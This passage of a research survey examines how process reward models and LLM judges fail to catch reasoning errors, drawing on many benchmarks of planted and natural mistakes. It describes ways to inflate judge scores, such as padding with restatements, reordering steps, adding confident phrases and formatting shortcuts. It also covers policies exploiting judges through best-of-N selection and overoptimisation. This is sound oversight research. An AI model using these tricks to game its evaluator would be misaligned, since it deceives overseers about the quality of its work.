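Tiwari and colleagues built PRM-BiasBench by making eight kinds of edit to solutions from PROCESSBENCH. GPT-4o wrote the edits and then checked that each had the intended effect. The researchers inspected by hand the pairs of original and edited solutions whose scores differed by more than 0.5.

They tested two PRMs, each with 7 billion parameters. The Qwen PRM, developed by Zhang and colleagues, looks for the first wrong step, so Tiwari and colleagues scored each chain by its lowest step score. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used the last step's score. The table gives the mean change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

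| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the wording shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the wording within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

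Both PRMs' scores barely changed when GPT-4o reworded the reasoning, so neither model simply scores longer text higher. But the rewordings were presumably about as fluent as the originals, so the scores of a model that measured only fluency would have barely changed too. Correct reasoning in clumsy prose would have been a harder test.

The inserted assumptions are the most direct test of logic. In one example, a solution about remainders on division by 20 suddenly assumes that two numbers, a and b, are greater than 20. Across the solutions edited this way, the Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.78 on average. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the changes in its score cluster at −1 and near 0. If every change were exactly −1 or 0, a mean of −0.78 would imply that 22% of the edited solutions kept their full score.

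The Skywork PRM's score fell by only 0.15, but the false assumption may not have fooled it. If the later steps do not use the assumption, the final answer is still right, and a PRM that estimates the chance of a right answer should lower its score only slightly.

Strangely, both PRMs objected more to changed numbers in the question than to an unrelated question. The first edit changes the question so that Jeff's work is 8 miles away and he goes seven times a week, but the solution still uses 3 miles and five times. The second replaces the question with one about the length of a red rope, but the solution is still about Jeff. A sound judge would reject both solutions outright. These PRMs seem to detect mismatched numbers more readily than a solution unrelated to its question.

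For the unrelated questions, however, the paper's text and table are inconsistent. The text describes the Skywork PRM as reliably penalising the mismatch, with changes that peak around −0.8, and the Qwen PRM as largely missing it. In the table, the Skywork PRM has the smaller average fall of the two, at 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Cantelli's inequality limits how much of a distribution can lie far to one side of its mean. With this mean and standard deviation, at most 15% of the changes can be −0.8 or lower, so the text and table cannot both be right about the Skywork PRM. A figure caption also describes the Qwen PRM as missing inserted assumptions, which is hard to reconcile with the value of −0.78. Tiwari and colleagues' claim that the two PRMs have opposite weaknesses is therefore uncertain, because it depends partly on these results.

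Comparisons between the two columns also need care. The Qwen PRM's average score can fall by 0.85 only if it gave the original solutions an average of at least 0.85. The Skywork PRM may have scored the originals lower, which would leave less room for a fall.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". The edits alone do not support such a strong statement about the Qwen PRM, whose scores changed sharply for two of the four edits that altered more than wording. Their better evidence is that training policies against PRMs raised the PRM scores without a matching rise in accuracy.

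### Padding, reordering and confident phrases

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, edited the structure of solutions in ways that should leave a judge's verdict unchanged. To get right and wrong solutions that looked alike, they first had Llama 3 70B write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems. For half of the collection, the same model then planted a plausible mistake, such as a flipped sign, near the middle of a correct solution and continued in the same style to a wrong answer. These corrupted solutions are very close to the simplest kind of locally plausible but globally wrong chain, with one false step and valid deductions after it. Reviewers read 200 of them and found that 98% kept the tone and format of the original.

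On the 4,687 solutions that remained after filtering, scores from the *Math-Shepherd* PRM had a correlation of 0.381 with correctness. If half the solutions were right, and the scores of right and wrong solutions followed bell curves of equal width, this correlation would mean that a random right solution outscored a random wrong one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best of the five PRMs reached a correlation of 0.434, or about 75% under the same assumptions.

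These figures probably understate what the PRMs can detect, because Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores for every PRM, which dilutes a single low score.

They then made three kinds of edit that kept the final answer:

- They added steps that only restated earlier ones, with openings such as "Let me restate what we have so far".
- They changed the order of steps that did not depend on one another.
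- They put phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition" in front of steps.

The table shows the percentage of solutions whose score rose by more than a tenth of its original value.

| PRM | Correlation before editing | Added steps | Changed order | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | 0.381 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen | 0.434 | 47.6 | 21.5 | 13.9 |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 11.8 | 30.2 | 9.5 |
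| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 38.8 | 15.1 | 8.1 |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The Qwen PRM's scores correlated most strongly with correctness, but were also the easiest to inflate by adding steps. The RLHFlow PRM's scores hardly changed, but they carried little information even without the added steps. The 10% threshold can also make a model that gives high scores look robust, because a score above 0.91 cannot rise by 10% without exceeding the maximum of 1.

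Simple arithmetic explains when padding works. Suppose a chain has k steps with an average score of r, so its step scores add up to kr. Someone inserts m more steps with an average score of a. The new mean is

(kr + ma) / (k + m).

Subtracting the old mean, r, which equals (kr + mr) / (k + m), gives the change:

m(a − r) / (k + m).

The mean therefore rises whenever the added steps score better than the chain's existing average. Adding five restatements that score 0.95 to ten steps that average 0.70 raises the mean by 5/15 × 0.25, or about 0.08, to 0.78. The same restatements would raise the mean of a ten-step chain that averages 0.90 by less than 0.02, so padding helps low-scoring chains most. The gain cannot exceed the gap a − r, however many steps one adds. If the aggregation rule is the minimum, extra steps cannot raise the score.

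This derivation assumes that the original steps keep their scores. But a PRM scores each step based on the text before it, so an insertion can change the score of every later step. If the original steps' average changes by d, the formula gains a second term, kd / (k + m). A restatement could therefore raise a chain's score even if the restatement itself scored poorly. *Math-Shepherd*'s average score fell slightly, by 0.027, when solutions were padded, although more than a fifth of the solutions gained over 10%.

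Reordering affected *Math-Shepherd* the most, lowering its correlation with correctness from 0.381 to 0.229. Shihab and colleagues attribute this to added noise. If reordering changes scores at random, the correlation is multiplied by σ/√(σ² + η²), where σ² is the variance of the original scores and η² that of the noise. But this formula requires the changes to be unrelated to correctness, and their plot of the scores suggests otherwise. Reordering raised the scores of wrong solutions towards those of right solutions, whose scores stayed roughly the same.

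Some of these reorderings also broke the reasoning. Annotators checked a sample of 500 edited solutions and rejected 11.3% of the reordered ones, compared with 3.6% of the padded ones. Shihab and colleagues discarded the rejected solutions, but similar failures probably remain among the unchecked ones.

The edits affected a prompted judge much less. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, asked whether each solution was correct, lost at most 0.014 in correlation under any edit. Its correlation before the edits was 0.340, lower than that of four of the five PRMs, so it was more stable but no better at finding errors.

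Shihab and colleagues tried three ways of catching the edited solutions, all on *Math-Shepherd*. The best took the lower of the PRM's score and the prompted judge's score. It detected 34% of reordered solutions and 19% of padded ones, while wrongly flagging 5% to 6% of unedited ones. A length penalty detected 22% and 13%, respectively. The third method, which flagged scores outside the range for honest solutions, detected none, because the edits shift scores within that range.

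### Which planted errors get through

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares judges on different kinds of flaw. GPT-4o planted errors in correct solutions from PRM800K, and volunteers who checked a tenth of the results approved over 92% of the changes. The score combines how well a judge recognises right steps with how well it recognises wrong ones. Random guessing scores 50, and people scored 83.8 overall. The table shows the scores for people, the best of 14 open PRMs (a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters), the average PRM and GPT-4o as a prompted judge.

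| Flaw | People | Best PRM | Average PRM | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 57.0 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 58.8 | 52.9 | 62.4 |
| Missing condition | 81.6 | 60.3 | 54.4 | 62.5 |
| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 71.2 | 59.5 | 65.7 |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 81.3 | 72.2 | 56.3 | 70.7 |
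| False statement | 84.8 | 73.7 | 61.5 | 72.0 |
| False statement made confidently | 86.1 | 78.6 | 64.2 | 71.1 |

The low scores for redundant steps matter least, because a redundant step is not wrong and a judge of validity should accept it. The low scores for missing conditions are more worrying. These errors resemble the square-root chain that never checks its candidates. The best PRM trails people by 21 points on missing conditions but by only 8 on confident false statements, which a judge can often catch from a single line. GPT-4o trails people by 19 points on missing conditions, so the weakness is not limited to PRMs.

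*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by the kind of reasoning they affect, such as restating a problem, splitting it into parts or drawing a final conclusion. GPT-4o again planted the errors, in 2,995 solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered out any that did not look plausible.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, the best of the six PRMs they tested, scored 86.9 on solutions that drew a wrong final conclusion from sound intermediate results, but only 55.8 on solutions that restated the problem as a different one. Restating errors usually come in the first or second step, and much of what follows can be correct work on the wrong problem. The low score bears on the question Xu and colleagues' experiment left open, because it suggests that a PRM often misses the change of problem even when it is given the original question. OpenAI's o3-mini, a prompted judge and the best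 model overall, scored 62.4 on the same errors.

Judges also tended to flag errors late. In one example, a solution to a differential equation omits the substitution that would fix the constant C. A PRM passed that step and flagged an error only three steps later, when the undetermined constant caused a visible mistake. Flagging an error late is enough to reject a solution, but a policy trained on these step scores would learn that the omission was fine.

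Much of the PRMs' weakness comes from accepting too many wrong steps. In *Socratic-PRMBench*, the Qwen PRM passed 90.8% of the correct steps but caught only 42.9% of the wrong ones, whereas o3-mini passed 82.6% and caught 69.0%. In *PRMBench*, one PRM from the RLHFlow project passed 95% of correct steps and caught 13% of wrong ones.

The Skywork PRM showed the opposite bias, catching 93.0% of wrong steps in *Socratic-PRMBench* but accepting only 22.7% of correct ones. This may reflect the test more than the PRM, because any fixed cut-off will treat a low value estimate for a correct step as a judgement that the step is wrong. Song and colleagues' figures for the same PRM do little to settle this, because one table gives its overall score as 65.1 and another gives it as 36.2.

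### When the style is unfamiliar

Edited solutions mostly keep the style of ordinary textbook answers, but newer reasoning models produce long stretches of trial, doubt and correction before the final answer. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested whether the Qwen PRM could guide such models. At each step, a policy generated five possible continuations and the PRM selected one to keep.

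The PRM's guidance helped all four ordinary mathematical models on all three collections of problems. One of them, DeepSeekMath-7B, went from 11% to 18.8% on olympiad problems. The three reasoning models did worse with the guidance in eight of nine comparisons. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 34% to 29.8% on a collection of science and mathematics questions. In the ninth comparison, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 24% to 41.5% on olympiad problems, a large gain that the paper does not explain.

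To find out why the PRM failed, Dontsov and colleagues tried to predict its scores from the activity in each of its 28 layers, using a simple linear formula. The early layers predicted almost none of the variation in scores for ordinary solutions, but for reasoning models' solutions the second layer already accounted for more than 60% of it. A model has done very little processing by its second layer, so the scores probably depend heavily on superficial features of the text.

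Dontsov and colleagues also decomposed the PRM's activity into 32,768 features and found 50 that responded mainly to reasoning models' writing. Of these, 40 responded to formatting such as spacing, punctuation and special characters. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many features chosen to distinguish two kinds of text that differ in formatting were bound to respond to formatting. Showing that these features drive the scores would require switching them off and seeing whether the scores change.

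The findings seem to conflict with those of Tiwari and colleagues, who found that changes of wording barely affect the same PRM's scores. This is probably because GPT-4o's rewordings stayed within the range of styles in the PRM's training data, while the reasoning models' writing fell outside it.

### Small judges and recognisable edits

Most of the judges in these experiments are open models from 2024 and 2025 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The larger prompted models did better, and the leading models of late 2026 are much better at math than any of them, so the error rates above are a poor guide to today's best judges. But model size does not affect the confusion between whether a step is correct and how likely it is to lead to a correct answer, or the arithmetic by which padding changes a score.

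Judges may also be able to tell that a solution has been edited. If a language model inserts an assumption that the rest of the solution never mentions, a judge might mark the solution down because it reads oddly, without having followed the logic. The tests would then overstate how well judges detect errors. Reviewers found few stylistic differences in Shihab and colleagues' corrupted solutions, but a model may detect cues that people overlook.

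One alternative is to have people plant the errors. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) does this with solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, adding flaws such as a lemma applied without justification. This gives the researchers more control over the type and severity of each flaw. But people choose these errors, whereas a policy's own mistakes are ones that a language model was likely to generate, and a judge built from a similar model may accept those mistakes for the same reason.

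## Errors that judges miss in ordinary solutions and proofs

To test judges on mistakes that models make unprompted, researchers collect models' solutions to ordinary problems and ask experts to find the errors.

### Locating the first error

PROCESSBENCH contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models. Of these, 400 are for school problems from GSM8K, and the rest are for much harder problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, with 1,000 solutions for each. Half the solutions in each set reach the right answer. Three experts looked for the first error in every solution, and when they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict.

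The F1 score combines the share of first errors a judge locates with the share of sound solutions it accepts, and stays close to the lower of the two. A judge that locates 40% of first errors and accepts 90% of sound solutions scores 55, and a judge that accepts everything scores 0.

Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, a check against the reference answer would therefore pass slightly more flawed solutions than sound ones. The twelve models Zheng and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures describe an older generation, but the share of flawed solutions rose with difficulty for every model.

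Judges also find errors harder to locate as the problems get harder. The table gives F1 scores from the original test.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork PRM, 7 billion | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
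| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The Skywork PRM's collapse is partly due to its cut-off. Zheng and colleagues used the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K, which is too strict for value estimates on harder problems. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) support this explanation in *GPRM*, where they report that the PRM accepted 82.9% of the sound solutions on GSM8K but only 31.9% on OlympiadBench.

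The first three experts agreed on where the error was in only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions kept in the test, so disputable labels may explain some of the decline in scores. Label quality can hardly explain the gap between o1-mini and the PRMs, though, because all of them were scored against the same labels. The main difference is probably that o1-mini reasons at length before it gives a verdict.

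### The scores of 2026

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on PROCESSBENCH and on its own collection of 3,595 solutions in science and logic. Fifteen models wrote those solutions, and three annotators with university degrees looked for the first error in each. The table shows F1 scores for three prompted models with extended reasoning switched on and for the two PRMs that did best on PROCESSBENCH.

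| Judge | PROCESSBENCH | Science and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen PRM, 72 billion | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM, 7 billion | 77.8 | 28.7 |

None of these judges matches the average F1 of 87.9 that o1-mini scored in 2024. GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be worse at finding mathematical errors than a small model from two years earlier. The two teams ran their tests separately, and a judge gets a higher F1 when it agrees with the annotators about where an error begins, which is partly a matter of convention.

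Sun and colleagues' breakdown of the science and logic results supports this reading. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 missed the first error in 18.1% of flawed solutions and objected to an earlier step in another 41.7%. Those early objections count as failures, even though the judge still rejects a flawed solution. Some may identify real errors that the annotators overlooked. The four best PRMs averaged 22.7% early objections and 52.7% misses. Their weakness is therefore more dangerous for oversight, because they are more likely to let a flawed solution through.

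PRMs did worst on knowledge errors, where a step introduces a false claim from outside the problem. The four best PRMs missed 67.2% of these on average, compared with 50.5% of logical errors. Catching a knowledge error, like catching any false premise, requires prior knowledge of the relevant fact. The four best prompted models missed only 28.9% of knowledge errors, probably because they are larger and have learned more facts.

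A judge may also misplace an error because it hasn't been given the later steps. Most PRMs score a step using only the question and the text so far, so they cannot distinguish a dead end that the policy later abandons from a mistake that it builds on. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that a judge without the later steps located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, pointed to the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. With the later steps included, the share of wrong locations fell to 15.7%. Their 14-billion-parameter judge, which takes the whole solution as input, scored 75.8 on PROCESSBENCH.

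Judges have the same difficulty when the policy is an agent that uses tools. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. An early mistake tends to cause visible problems later, which are easier to recognise than the mistake itself.

### Proofs

When a problem has a numerical answer, a judge that solves it independently and gets a different number has reason to reject the solution, even if it cannot find the faulty step. Comparing conclusions doesn't expose a faulty proof, because the problem states the conclusion in advance, so flawed and correct proofs end the same way.

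In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) hoped to use GPT-5 as an automatic grader. They had GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker open model, write 24 proofs for each of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 proofs contained critical errors, but GPT-5, set to reason at length, accepted seven.

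That is an error rate of 14.6%. If the 48 verdicts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 27%, but the proofs cover only two problems and probably share many mistakes, which widens the range further. The more informative result is that a majority vote over five verdicts did not solve the problem, which suggests that particular proofs fooled the judge repeatedly. If GPT-5 had instead had an independent 14.6% chance of accepting a wrong proof each time, it would have accepted only about 2.5% of the proofs three or more times out of five, or roughly one of the 48. Giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison did not help either.

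High accuracy on a collection of proofs can also be misleading. On one collection, Mahdavi and colleagues tested a rule that uses no mathematics. It rejects every proof if the problem mentions a triangle, and accepts any other proof only if it contains three dashes in a row. The rule was right 65.1% of the time, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 61.4%. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, tend to separate sections with dashes. A small classifier given only a numerical summary of each text reached 75.3%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 70.6%.

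A judge can learn such shortcuts in training. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to match human verdicts on proofs. On a different set of competition proofs, training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 22.9% to 54.0%. They also tested the model on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers, choosing equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem so that topic and style would reveal little. On these, the share of accepted solutions that were correct rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, a difference within the noise, while the share of right solutions that the model accepted fell from 67.4% to 17.2%. The model had become much stricter but not noticeably better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They suspect that it had mostly learned to notice faults of presentation, such as missing justifications.

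*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for university mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1, and seven language models then marked the same proofs. On average, Claude Opus 4.5 scored the proofs 0.18 higher than the experts did, DeepSeek-V3 0.20 higher, Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 higher and Llama 4 Maverick 0.36 higher.

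Average scores don't show which proofs a judge overrated, but pass rates give a minimum for how many failing proofs it accepted. Llama 4 Maverick gave a passing score, 0.9 or higher, to 90.2% of proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if it passed every proof the experts passed, it must also have passed at least about 70% of the proofs they failed, or 22.5% of all proofs. Not all of these were badly wrong, since a proof with a moderate gap could score 0.75 and fail.

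Stronger judges do better, though by less than their size suggests. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less consistent, giving the same verdict three times in a row up to 25 percentage points less often.

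The smaller judges did worse than the larger ones almost entirely because they accepted more bad proofs. On average they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the larger models did, but rejected sound ones only 1.1 points more often. Naik and colleagues read the mistakes and found two common patterns. In one, the judge repeats the proof's faulty inference in its own words and then approves it. In the other, it identifies a gap, fills it with its own argument, and passes the proof as if the policy had written that argument.

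A judge that shows either pattern may still know enough mathematics to find the error. Naik and colleagues had a coding agent search for prompts that would direct GPT-OSS-120B to particular kinds of error. For nearly all of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of twelve prompts led the model to the right objection, while the strictest single prompt did so for 108. Objections were judged against GPT-5 Mini's descriptions of the errors, only 15 of which the researchers checked by hand. With some of the prompts, the model also rejected more than a third of the sound proofs. For the larger models too, the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. One demanding step-by-step prompt cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% because it led the model to reject correct proofs.

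### Rapid progress on policy papers

Research papers in economics provide the strongest evidence that these weaknesses are temporary. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) study papers that estimate the effects of public policies, such as taxes and subsidies. Their project used AI to write 1,000 such papers between January and April 2026, far too many to check by hand. To test whether AI could check them, they created a classification of errors called CRED and measured recall, the share of known errors that a judge reports.

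The first reasoning models caught around 30% of errors. By February 2026, about eighteen months later, the best models caught five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%. The lowest cost of catching half the errors fell about ninetyfold in a year.

After a change this large, a judge's error rate from 2024 or 2025 may no longer apply. The change also shows that current models can recognise many kinds of defects in long technical documents without being told where to look. However, the 99% figure comes from papers with a single error each. Recall was lower when a paper contained several errors, although not every new model has been tested on such papers. Lower recall matters less when a judge is rejecting a paper, which requires finding only one serious error, than when it is certifying a corrected version, which requires finding all of them.

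To test recall, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they usually insert them. As with edited solutions, an inserted error may stand out. For example, if an editor changes the stated sample size, the old number may survive in a table. A policy that makes its own mistake early on usually builds the rest of the argument around it, so there may be no such contradiction to find. Inserted errors are also limited to types that somebody thought of, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott state that their results apply only to errors in their classification.

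Recall also ignores false alarms, so a judge could get perfect recall by reporting every possible error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured how many reported errors were real, but for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, because it was the leading model when they ran that part of the study. They also found that the judges' stated confidence was too unreliable to use for deciding which papers could skip human review.

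### What an acceptance is worth

Even an accurate judge can be wrong about most of the solutions it accepts if correct solutions are rare. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and 1% of solutions are correct. Out of 10,000 solutions, the judge accepts 95 of the 100 correct ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 590 accepted solutions, or 16%, are correct.

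In general, if a share p of the solutions are correct, and the judge accepts correct solutions at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, then the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The table applies this to judges that accept 95% of correct solutions. Its last column uses GPT-5's rate of seven wrong proofs in 48.

| Share of solutions that are correct | Accepts 1% of wrong ones | Accepts 5% of wrong ones | Accepts 14.6% of wrong ones |
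|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| 20% | 96% | 83% | 62% |
| 5% | 83% | 50% | 26% |
| 1% | 49% | 16% | 6% |

Within each column, the judge stays the same and only the difficulty of the work changes. Many benchmarks test a judge on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a developer who does the same sees only the results in the top row. The problems people would most like help with, which models can barely solve, belong at the bottom.

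Mahdavi and colleagues tested their Qwen judge on a set of recent competition proofs, few of which were correct. Before its extra training, and with a general-purpose prompt, the judge accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18.3% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt raised that share to 57.6%, though the judge then rejected about one correct proof in eight.

A policy's share of correct solutions can vary widely between kinds of problem. In *QEDBench*, Gonzalez and colleagues' experts passed all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs about differential equations but only 27.3% of its combinatorics proofs. They passed 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's combinatorics proofs. If the judge that accepts 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones accepted a combinatorics proof, the chance that it was correct would be 88% for the first model and 66% for the second. A user therefore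 can't rely much on the judge's verdict without knowing how good the policy is at that kind of problem, and nobody knows this in advance for new problems.

The calculation also assumes that the judge's two rates stay fixed, but they change with the problems and with the policy.

### Stronger policies and better-hidden errors

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of wrong solutions to mathematics problems when Llama-3.1-8B wrote them, but 17% when a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, did. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, repeats these figures without naming the models.

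In the full experiment, Zhou and colleagues used fifteen models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem and judged solutions from all fifteen. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 that tested knowledge and 901 that tested reasoning in ordinary language. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the reference answer, which the judges did not see.

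Strong policies fail mainly on hard problems, so to make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues measured rejection rates only on problems where every policy had produced at least one wrong solution. They randomly chose one wrong solution per problem from each policy, repeated this eight times, and averaged the results. On these problems, nearly all the judges still rejected fewer wrong solutions from stronger policies, in all three subject areas. Two judges that reasoned at length showed the same pattern, although their rejection rates apparently fell less.

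Zhou and colleagues' explanation involves reasoning that is locally plausible but globally wrong. In the cases they examined, weak policies contradicted themselves or made arithmetic mistakes, while strong policies missed a case early on and then reasoned consistently to a well-organised wrong answer. To test this more broadly, they had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, elementary mistakes and missing final answers. The stronger the policy, the fewer of its wrong solutions contained any of these. So as policies improve, a growing share of their remaining errors are ones that a step-by-step reading does not reveal.

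Faulty reference answers could account for some of the fall. If the reference answer to a problem is wrong, every correct solution counts as wrong, and a judge that accepts one appears to have made a mistake. Such problems would always pass the filter, since every policy seems to fail on them, and a strong policy's "wrong" solutions to them would more often be right. Zhou and colleagues used several programs and two language models to compare answers, which reduces format mismatches but cannot correct a faulty reference. The headline comparison also pairs a Qwen judge with a Qwen policy at the low end, and related models may miss the same errors. Neither objection seems likely to explain a fall this large, or one that appears across model families and subjects.

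Judges also tend to reject more correct solutions as problems get harder. Gupta and Joshi cite a rejection rate of 0.6% for correct solutions on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. They attribute these figures to the same judge, but the figures seem to come from a separate analysis of GPT-4o's verdicts. Judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the policy's, so they reject correct solutions when their own answer is wrong. If 1% of solutions were correct and the judge in the earlier calculation accepted 51% of the correct ones instead of 95%, the share of accepted solutions that were correct would drop from 16% to 9%.

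The fall from 0.68 to 0.17 is between different policies at one point in time. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has directly measured whether a judge gets worse in the same way at judging a single policy as that policy improves through training. The models are also old, and judges have improved along with policies. However, GPT-5 accepted wrong proofs even from a clearly weaker model, so using a judge that is stronger than the policy is not enough by itself.

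A change in the rejection rate matters mostly because it changes how much an acceptance raises the odds that a solution is correct. An acceptance multiplies those odds by a/b, the ratio of the two acceptance rates. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution, this factor would be about 3.1 for the weaker policy and only 1.2 for the stronger one. If the weaker policy is right 50% of the time, the judge's approval raises the chance of a correct solution to 76%. If the stronger policy is right 80% of the time, approval raises the chance to only 83%. The stronger policy's accepted solutions are still more reliable, but almost all of that reliability comes from the policy. On problems that the stronger policy solves only 5% of the time, the same factor of 1.2 would raise the chance to just 6%.

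## Error rates and exploitable errors: what selection and training do

A judge's error rate on a particular set of solutions does not show whether a policy can find one of those errors and repeat it. Suppose two judges each accept 5% of wrong solutions. The first accepts them at random, so a policy has no pattern to learn. The second accepts every solution that opens with a certain phrase, as 5% of wrong solutions happen to do. The two judges get the same result on a fixed test, but a policy trained against the second can learn to use the phrase, and then almost all its wrong solutions pass.

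### Selecting from too many samples

Selection can turn up errors of the second kind even though it leaves the policy unchanged. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and a set of ORMs called verifiers. They trained each verifier on 100 solutions per problem and used it to choose among new ones. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem grew to 400, and fell after that. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The policy had not learned to write such solutions, but a larger sample was more likely to contain one, as with the ORM that Lightman and colleagues tested on easy MATH problems.

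Accuracy falls as the sample grows only if the very highest scores go to wrong solutions more often than slightly lower scores do. Purely random errors would not cause this. If a judge makes random errors at fixed rates, the accuracy of the chosen solution approaches the share of accepted solutions that are correct as the sample grows, then levels off. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier. They suspect their verifiers often relied on coarse cues and did little real checking.

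### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means optimising for an imperfect score so hard that true quality falls. Measuring it with human judges would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

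They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the original policy. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score under best-of-N followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning the formula was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. The divergence under best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

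They also worked out what independent noise alone would do. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus noise, and both follow bell curves. Among responses that score s above average, the expected true score is above average by

s × Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)].

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in measured score is a gain in true score. The true score still rises whenever the measured one does, so this kind of noise makes selection less efficient without making the responses worse. The observed fall in true score therefore requires either noise with more extreme values or errors that depend on the content of the response.

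A policy with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise any sooner than one with 1.2 billion. This seems to conflict with the finding that judges are less likely to catch the errors of stronger policies. But these reward models scored how well a response followed an instruction, and strong policies may have a smaller advantage in that setting than in hiding a mathematical mistake.

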